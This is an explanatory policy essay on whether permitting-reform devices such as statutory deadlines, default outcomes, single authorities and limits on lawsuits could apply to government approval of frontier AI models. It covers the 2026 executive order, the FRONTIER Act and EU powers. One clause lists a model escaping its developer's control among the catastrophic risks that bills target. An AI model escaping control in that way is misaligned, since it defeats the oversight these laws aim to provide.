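# Permitting-reform devices and public approval of advanced AI: deadlines, default approval, single authorities and limits on litigation

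## Why approval procedures stall, and what permitting reformers propose

Permitting reform means changing the law to make government approval of projects faster and more certain. It usually concerns housing, power lines, pipelines and roads, which often cannot go ahead until one or more public bodies approve them. Reformers have proposed deadlines, rules for what happens when a deadline passes, a single deciding authority, limits on lawsuits, and public consultation at the start of the process. These proposals are now relevant to artificial intelligence because a growing number of people want the most powerful AI systems to need public approval too.

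The best-known version of that demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is also "strong public buy-in". They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan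 Rice. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

The signatories did not say who would judge whether the two conditions hold, or set a date by which anyone must take up the question. Scientific consensus could mean a survey of researchers, a vote in a national academy or a finding by a regulator. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, an act of a legislature or a series of favorable polls. Hardin reports that in the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described this result as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, apparently by counting everyone who had not chosen the status quo. If one poll can yield 64% or 95%, a law that requires public buy-in needs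 to state the question and the threshold in advance.

The vagueness caused an argument at once, much of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", in Mowshowitz's paraphrase. He was particularly worried about the "until proven safe" element because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark's analogy is a fair defence of signing, but it doesn't help the official who would have to run the procedure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, conceded that the text was not a detailed policy proposal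 and that much work remained. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which raises the question of who accepts it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition statement, in effect calls for a permit requirement. It asks for "pre-development review and independent oversight" of highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious, by overseers with real power to prohibit them.

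### How a procedure can block without refusing

An authorization procedure is a legal process in which an activity may not begin, or may not continue, until a public body permits it. Building permits and the approval of new medicines both work this way. An official who never decides therefore blocks a new project just as a refusal would, but a refusal normally comes with reasons and a signature, and the applicant can contest it.

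A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a project by refusing, delaying or suing. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a system with so many veto points that it cannot act. Outright refusal accounts for only part of the trouble, because procedures also stall in four quieter ways:

- **No time limit.** The law sets no date for a decision, so the authority is never late.
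- **Silence.** A date exists, but nothing follows when the authority misses it.
- **Divided authority.** Several bodies must agree, and none of them answers for the whole.
- **Reopening in court.** A judge sends a finished decision back to an earlier stage.

All four occur under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), the main American statute on environmental review. Zachary Liscow's *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025) describes how it works. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of many projects that use federal land, water or money, or that need a federal regulator's approval. Agencies exempt categories of projects that they expect to do no significant harm. They write an environmental assessment when the effects are unknown, and a full environmental impact statement, which also examines alternatives, when significant effects look likely.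 Agencies completed an average of 142 final impact statements a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with roughly 9,300 assessments a year over a similar period, so the notorious delays affect a small group of mostly very large projects. NEPA's requirements are mainly procedural, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may still approve the project that causes it. When NEPA stops a project, it generally does so through delay, cost or a court order.

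A company that wants to run a power line across several states and a stretch of federal land may have to wait for an environmental review under NEPA. For most of its history the statute set no time limit for the review, and impact statements came to take about four years on average, though a study cited in *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (Associated Press, 2025) puts reviews at nearly five. Congress added a two-year limit in 2023, but if an agency misses it, the project is neither approved nor refused. The company may petition a court to set a new deadline, but it has to wait in the meantime. The line may also need approvals under the laws on clean water, endangered species and historic preservation, as well as any that states and localities require.

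Even if every one of those bodies agrees, opponents can still sue, arguing that the impact statement was not thorough enough, and they commonly ask the court to block construction while the case runs. Liscow puts the median duration, before appeals, at 18 months for suits that fail on every point and two and a half years for suits that succeed on one. An average review followed by a median failed lawsuit takes about five and a half years, even if nobody with authority over the power line ever rejects it.

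Delay also leads to more delay. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) explains that every required step needs the attention of managers who already oversee several other matters, so even a minor step can become a bottleneck. The delay gives opponents time to lobby, and an election or a change of appointees can then end the brief period in which the agency could have acted. The risk of a lawsuit also affects agencies whose actions are never reviewed in court. Roughly one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, and agencies respond by avoiding actions likely to provoke a suit, or by spending effort on strengthening the record instead of on the decision.

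Bagley's most telling example is review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which involves no court. This White House unit of about four dozen people has had to review between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year, with a deadline of 90 or 120 days. Lisa Heinzerling, a legal scholar who worked at the Environmental Protection Agency, reports that many rules stay there far longer, some for years. Cass Sunstein, who ran the office under Obama, defends such delays as a sign that important points need more discussion. He may well be right about particular rules, but the delay still leaves the agency without a decision.

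Bagley writes mostly about regulations, though, and an activity can continue while a regulation is stalled, whereas it cannot start while its permit is stalled. The same delay that keeps a power line from being built would protect AI developers if it held up the rule that first required them to seek permission.

### Abundance, and the case for procedure

Bagley wants his fellow liberals to stop treating procedure as good in itself. Administrative lawyers usually defend strict procedures by saying that they make powerful agencies legitimate and keep agencies from serving narrow interests. He thinks both claims are exaggerated. He points out that New Deal progressives cared about results and distrusted legal technicality. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s, influenced by the civil rights movement, turned to lawsuits and procedural rights, and later liberals followed them. He argues that Congress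 and the president could still restrain agencies if there were fewer procedures.

An essay published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, credits Bagley with persuading a group now called abundance liberals, among them the journalist Ezra Klein. The main text of the abundance agenda is *Abundance* (2025), by Klein and Derek Thompson. Its thesis, as quoted in the publisher Simon & Schuster's reading guide, is that a society needs to "build and invent more of what we need". Thompson told MPR News (*Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein's new book looks at 'failed liberal policies'*, 2025) that liberalism had turned from a politics of building into a politics of blocking. A summary by EESI, an environmental policy institute, lists legalism among the trends that Klein and Thompson hold responsible. The book offers few blueprints, and they describe it, in a passage quoted by a Commonweal reviewer, as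 "less a set of policy solutions than a new set of questions".

Liscow proposes limiting lawsuits only as part of what he calls a "green bargain". Opponents of a project would lose some of their power to sue after the decision. In exchange, the public would get a better-organised say before the decision, agencies would get the capacity to plan well, and communities would get ways to negotiate with builders or to decide by popular means.

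Critics answer that procedure protects people who have little other power. The campaign group Food & Water Watch calls the abundance agenda deregulation that ignores the harms. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, told the Associated Press that environmental review is "a tool to prevent costly, harmful mistakes". Liscow himself concedes much of this. He notes that after NEPA passed, inner-city highways became considerably less likely to follow existing plans, which were often very damaging, though he does not claim that NEPA was the cause. He also grants that officials must now give their reasons on the record, and that for some disadvantaged communities a NEPA suit is the last chance to fight a project that unfairly targets them.

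He replies that the rich make the best use of procedure, because it is complicated and expensive. In a 2023 paper, he and his co-authors found that after NEPA the more expensive highways went disproportionately to rich areas. This is decent evidence against the idea that procedural rights reliably help the weak. But it does not show that the weak would do better without them, and it comes from roads, where the people who lose out live next to the project. A failure of advanced AI could harm people who live far from the developer and don't know that an application is pending, so they would depend heavily on whoever decides it.

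### What counts as a decision

"Someone must decide," Liscow writes. To be decisive, an approval procedure must have a known body that approves or refuses an application by a known date, and the decision must hold. The date addresses open-ended reviews and silence, provided that something happens when it passes. The known body addresses divided authority. A decision holds when a losing party cannot undo it simply by repeating the same argument elsewhere, though new facts can still justify a challenge. An authority that refused every application, with reasons and on time, would be decisive by this standard, but most permitting reformers want more to be built and count faster approval as success.

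An authority can wrongly approve a dangerous project or wrongly refuse a safe one. Delay is a separate failure, since the authority has not yet made a judgment. While it lasts, a delay does as much harm as a wrong refusal if the project is safe, and no harm if the project is dangerous. The approval procedure is needed because nobody knows in advance whether the project is safe. Devices that cut delay can easily make one of the two errors more likely, because the authority has less time to gather information.

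Where a prohibition is already in force, supporters of the Superintelligence Statement can make a strong case for tolerating a stall, because decades of needless waiting would matter little next to the risk that a wrong approval ends in human extinction. Where there is no prohibition, a stall delays the law while developers carry on, so supporters need a process that can finish. A stall is also weaker than a refusal, because developers can wait for a new government and nobody has to put the reasons for stopping them on record. Opponents of a prohibition may also want a process that can reach a decision, since one that could never approve anything would bear out Ball's suspicion that the safety condition amounts to a permanent ban on research.

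### Where American reform stands

In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, a permitting-reform bill, by 221 votes to 196, with 11 Democrats in favour. The Associated Press said the bill would set clear deadlines for environmental reviews and limit who may sue and what courts may order. A wind-power association withdrew its support after a late amendment that would let the Trump administration keep blocking some offshore wind projects.

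A larger package, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, became law in December 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators wrote the bill, which runs to more than 400 pages. It combines review deadlines with a 150-day window for certain lawsuits and limits on revoking permits, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November (Lott, 2026, *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*). The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour and 11 Republicans against. Donald Trump signed it on 3 December, the date of the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

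The Act produced unusual coalitions, with labour unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel groups in support and many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, called the bill "agnostic about what gets built" in WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), and said that each side was betting that its own projects would win. In the same article, opponents complained that Congress had allowed too little time, input and debate for so large a change, and that the bill reduced the role of tribes and the public in permitting. CBS News reports that some Democrats feared the administration would use the new powers to speed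 up oil and gas while continuing to block renewable energy, and that later administrations would be unable to revoke the permits.

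## Government review of AI models in 2026

American companies don't need a federal permit to release an AI model, so permitting reformers have no approval procedure to speed up. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary review that Donald Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give the government stronger powers, and the European Union already has some such powers.

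### The executive order of 2 June

The order grew out of fears about hacking. The AI company Anthropic set off the policy process in April when it announced Mythos, a model with formidable cyber capabilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In May several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

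Trump nearly signed an AI executive order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives when it abruptly postponed the draft, which was nearly identical to the order he later signed. Trump pulled the draft amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The main change in the signed order was to shorten the government's maximum time with a model to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

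Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review. It gave three lead agencies, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"; the order does not specify one.

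The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge where one might have expected a civilian regulator. The benchmarks are classified, so the public cannot check them, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers.

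Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose together which partners get the model early, with the aim of securing critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and utilities.

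The 30 days therefore run before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no length for the period between that release and a public launch. Officials do not have to write a report, approve the model, object to it or reach any other conclusion. Even if 30 days is enough to test a model properly, the order uses it to limit access and sets no deadline for a decision.

A company that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that it may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. They also see the order as continuing the approach of 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release.

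Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could not use it to sue an NSA director who took months to make a designation, nor could a member of the public who thought the NSA had been careless.

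### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, but according to the Center for American Progress, these made both models unavailable to the public altogether. The department later lifted the controls. It had used powers separate from the June order, and people were already using both models when it acted.

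Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and it had told the government about their participation. The company said that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was limiting the launch at their request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release.

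OpenAI waited 12 days from preview to go-ahead, far less time than an environmental review under NEPA takes. But the agencies still had more than three weeks left to finish designing the framework. OpenAI had no published standard or deadline for the decision, and the order doesn't name anyone to approve releases. If the government had said no, OpenAI would have had no signed refusal to contest.

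In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework and declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask what it contains.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now runs a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It concedes that no single step created the system, but says that together the steps let officials set the standards for a model, choose who sees it early and decide when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. It says companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic, which had also been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February.

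The administration says companies are cooperating freely. In his order, Trump promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

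The order's no-licensing clause covers only what "this section" authorizes, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give to departments. The Commerce Department therefore kept whatever export powers it already had, so the think tank seems to overstate the conflict when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the clause. The clause is a weak protection for developers, because a company can take part in the voluntary review, satisfy the NSA and still lose its market if an official acts under a different statute.

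GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the claim. OpenAI was ready to launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it waited until they agreed, as a company would under a permit system. However, no law required OpenAI to wait, and the idea that it feared Anthropic's treatment is an inference. OpenAI described the preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. One launch also can't show what would happen to a developer that declined such a request.

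The think tank grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any check. In one hypothetical, officials secretly choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

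### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it with four colleagues, and it went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

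Developers would not need approval before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one still in development or used only inside the company. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The government could then not repeat June's export controls by citing imminent catastrophe, though perhaps it could for another reason.

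The emergency orders come in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the restriction, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

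The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force and, if the developer has requested a hearing, only after ruling on that request. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Read literally, these clauses mean that if the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the restriction ends and the developer can put the model back into use. Missing the deadline therefore favours the developer, even though the Secretary has already judged, at least provisionally, that a catastrophe may be imminent.

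Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. As of mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

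Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has focused on giving the government early access to AI models. His Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also require the Commerce Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of enactment. A later Warner bill called for access 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it on 29 September.

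The details of two other proposals are less settled. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. In July, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced an unrelated bill of the same name, which concerns AI-generated abuse imagery. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, lists as S. 2938.

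The table leaves out Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. A dash marks a term that is unconfirmed.

| Bill | Who decides | How long | If nobody decides | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, July) | NSA receives the model; power to refuse: — | Access at least 21 days before release | — | — |
| Warner's later bill | — | Access 45 days before release | — | — |
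| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The federal government; which office: — | — | — | The company, in federal court |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Up to 45 days (provisional); 90 days, renewable (final) | The model stays in use; any existing order lapses | The developer, in one federal district court, with one appeal court above it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | — | — | — | — |
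| SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | — | — | — | — |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | — | — | — | — |

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Its main proposal is a mandatory evaluation of frontier models before release, carried out by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A comment on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. It also suggests that government assessors, with roughly five frontier developers to cover, might be faster and more independent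 than the private ones OpenAI has in mind.

None of the bills in the table had become law by 1 December, and any that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Thune and Cruz will lose their majority posts. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes would not alter the emergency orders.

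More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, which suggests that voters want something done. But incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against the idea of a select House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Semafor.

### The European Union

Levi and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with significant penalties for breaking them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents leave the matter unclear, or to investigate a Europe-wide risk. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market.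 It can also fine a company that does not comply.

The Commission does not approve models in advance. A company must notify it when a model meets the criteria for the most heavily regulated class, but can release the model without waiting for a reply, so a model can reach the European public before any official has examined it. Those criteria are public, unlike the American benchmarks, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also notes. The Commission also has legal powers that no American agency has under the June order. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

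### Where each regime can still stall

The June order leaves three of the four causes of stalling in place: the lack of a time limit, silence from officials and divided authority. It limits access to 30 days but sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered and no limit on the trusted-partner stage. A developer that hears nothing may legally release its model, though OpenAI's behaviour suggests that developers will wait if officials ask them to. The NSA decides which models are covered, but the Commerce Department can restrict a model on its own. The fourth cause, a court reopening the matter, is unlikely because the order creates no enforceable rights and requires no decision that a judge could review.

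The FRONTIER Act deals with most of these problems once the Secretary of Commerce has issued an emergency order. The order has an end date and a known consequence if the Secretary does nothing more. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need their agreement. Lawsuits can go only through one district court and one court of appeals. Before an order is issued, a verifier has 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophe, but the July summary describes no deadline for the Secretary to respond, and the model stays in use in the meantime.

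Warner's bills would set a date for handing over a model, but their confirmed terms do not require anyone to judge it. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would let companies sue. Whether the other three causes would also affect it depends on provisions the senators have not published.

In the EU, a single authority, the Commission, reviews general-purpose AI models. Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act set no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and a model stays on the market if the Commission never starts one. A company that objects to a restriction can ask the EU's courts to annul it.

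## Statutory deadlines

The simplest way to keep a review from going on indefinitely is to set a deadline in law. Congress has done this many times, but agencies have often missed the deadlines. Sylvester, in *Compelling Compliance* (2024), cites a count of more than 1,400 statutory deadlines that federal agencies missed between 1995 and 2014, more than half of all the deadlines set in that period. Her example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which required agencies to stop accepting substandard driving licences within three years. When she wrote, agencies were due to start refusing them in May 2025, 17 years late.

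A deadline may do little to help an applicant even if the agency meets it. A two-year limit can constrain an agency tightly or hardly at all, depending on what starts the two years, what pauses them, who can extend them and what the agency must have produced by the end.

### The parts of the clock

Most statutory deadlines start to run only when an application is complete, since it would be unfair to hold an authority to a deadline before it has the papers it needs. *Amendment to H.R. 4776, as Reported*, a change to the House's SPEED Act proposed by Representative Harder of California, defined an application as a submission with "all information required by applicable law and regulation to support a final decision". That test is sensible, but the agency normally judges whether a submission meets it.

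NEPA gives agencies similar control over when the clock starts. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office that oversees NEPA, told Congress in a letter that an agency's report on a missed deadline must include the date on which the agency told the applicant that a right-of-way application was complete, began to define the scope of the review, or announced that it would prepare the document. The agency takes each of these steps itself, so the clock may not have started for a company that has filed its papers and heard nothing. The Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* warns that officials can use the period before an application to cut off projects they dislike, and that developers and courts can do little about deliberate delay.

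The bill that became the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act also set deadlines for this opening stage. As introduced in September 2026, it gave an agency 60 days to declare an application complete or identify what was missing, according to the National Law Review. The agency then had another 60 days to choose the level of review: no environmental document, an environmental assessment, or a full impact statement.

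Requests for information usually pause the clock or keep it from starting. Under the SPEED Act, a federal permitting bill, the 60 days for choosing a level of review began only when the applicant had sent any missing material, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank quoted in *House Passes SPEED Act, Advancing Federal Permitting Reform* (Heins 2025). Such a rule stops applicants from running down the clock by withholding documents, but an agency can use it to gain time by asking for one more study. Virginia has a partial remedy, a public tracking website that shows whether each permit is waiting for the applicant or for the government, according to *Laboratories of Bureaucracy*, a survey of state reforms by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

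Since 2023 an agency has been able to extend a NEPA deadline after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs to finish. The SPEED Act would have required the applicant's agreement. The added protection may be limited, because a company will probably agree if it expects the agency to deny its application otherwise.

The last part of a deadline is the event that ends it. NEPA's two-year period ends when the agency publishes the final impact statement, before the applicant has a permit. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) puts the median gap between the final statement and the formal decision at 2.8 months, and the average at 5.3. The project may also still need other federal permits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* argues that the focus on NEPA has obscured how much these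 other permits delay projects.

The 2026 bill therefore added deadlines after the review. The lead agency had 45 days from an impact statement to issue its decision. Other agencies in the review had 90 days to decide any remaining permits, and agencies outside it had 120. The 90- and 120-day limits were still in the bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), and none of the later changes listed in Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) concerns them. Across all the stages, a large project with a complete application and no extensions could wait about two years and eight months for its last federal permit without any agency missing a deadline.

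### Keeping to the deadline without deciding

An agency that controls when a deadline starts running can also restart it. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives a state up to one year to certify that a federally licensed project meets its water-quality rules, and a state that takes longer waives its authority to do so. California and Oregon avoided this limit for a group of hydroelectric dams on the Klamath River by agreeing with the owner, PacifiCorp, that it would withdraw and refile its request every year. This went on for more than a decade, until a federal appeals court held in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019) that the states had waived their authority. PacifiCorp had little reason to complain, because it could keep running the dams in the meantime. An AI developer whose model was already in use would also have little reason to object to such delays.

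An authority that is running out of time can also meet a deadline by rejecting the application for lack of information and inviting the applicant to reapply. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can meet its deadline for reviewing a new drug by sending the company a letter that lists what is wrong with the application. Such a refusal is often right, because the applicant should have to prove its case. But it causes delay when the authority could have settled the matter with another month's work and the applicant has to rejoin the queue.

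The 2026 bill was designed to block both methods for water certifications. According to Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), states would have to rule on completeness by a set date and would need clear and convincing evidence to justify a denial. This evidence standard would make it hard to deny an application just to meet the deadline, but also hard to deny one when the evidence is unclear. That may be acceptable for a pipeline crossing a river, but it would push a regulator with doubts about an AI model that might cause a catastrophe towards approving it.

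An agency can also choose a lighter review. Under the Trump administration's "Categorical Exclusions-First Approach", agencies first look for a way to exempt a project from detailed study. According to an administration statement carried in EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, agencies have adopted 195 such exclusions since the president took office, and the Interior Department can use emergency procedures to permit some energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. The policy is openly stated and may well suit most of these projects, but if it shortens review times, that will be partly because agencies are doing less reviewing.

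Zapatka and Landau's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that in 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews, agencies exempted the project from detailed study. The one-year and two-year limits apply only to the other 9%, though these include the largest projects.

### What the NEPA deadlines have changed

Congress set the two-year limit for impact statements and the one-year limit for assessments in June 2023. The Council on Environmental Quality's figures cover impact statements from before and after that date. They measure the time from the agency's public notice that it will prepare a statement to publication of the final version.

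| Year of final statement | Median time | Share finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Reviews have become faster, but most of the improvement came before the deadline existed. The median review time fell by more than a year between 2019 and 2021, and the share of reviews finished within two years was no higher in 2024 than in 2022. The council acknowledged that it could not yet show the deadline's effect, because agencies had begun many of the recent statements before the law passed.

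The figures also include only reviews that agencies finished. If an agency completed its easy cases and left the hard ones unfinished, its median would improve. The council suggested a better method, survival analysis, which follows all the reviews that began in a given year, including unfinished ones. The council also could not subtract pauses, because agencies have not recorded them consistently. The same weaknesses affect a comparison in C3 News Mag, which found that 39% of statements finished since the 2023 law met the two-year limit, compared with 29% before it.

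In the first two years after the law passed, agencies reported missing the deadline for 153 environmental assessments, 85 of them at the Army Corps of Engineers, and for only two impact statements. The low number for impact statements is weak evidence of compliance, because a statement started on the day the law passed would have reached its two-year limit on the last day of the count. Assessments had a one-year limit, so they are a better early test, and agencies missed that limit fairly often. The council relied on whatever the agencies chose to report.

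The Army Corps has a longer record with a different time limit. It aims to approve a mitigation bank, a site where a company restores wetlands to offset damage elsewhere, within 225 days of federal processing. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Time it Takes for Restoration* (2026) found that national processing times were fairly steady. The median had fallen by 12 days since the previous edition, but the average was still above the target.

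### Eighteen months for a nuclear reactor

The closest precedent for a deadline on a dangerous technology is the executive order on nuclear licensing that Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write rules requiring a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on any application to keep operating an existing one. The deadlines could be paused only for failures by the applicant. To enforce them, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the commission charges applicants, so that a slow review would cost the agency money.

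It is too early to tell whether this works. The order gave the commission 18 months to finish the rules, and even an application accepted on the day Trump signed it would not have reached its deadline until late November 2026. The best-known fast review completed since the order is of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The commission accepted the application in May 2024, a year before the order, and completed its safety evaluation in December 2025, well ahead of its original schedule. But the review covered only a permit to build, and TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the reactor. The case shows that the commission can work at roughly this pace when it gives a project priority. It will take years to learn whether the commission can do so for a queue of unfamiliar designs, and whether its judgments prove sound once the reactors are running.

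### How to enforce a deadline

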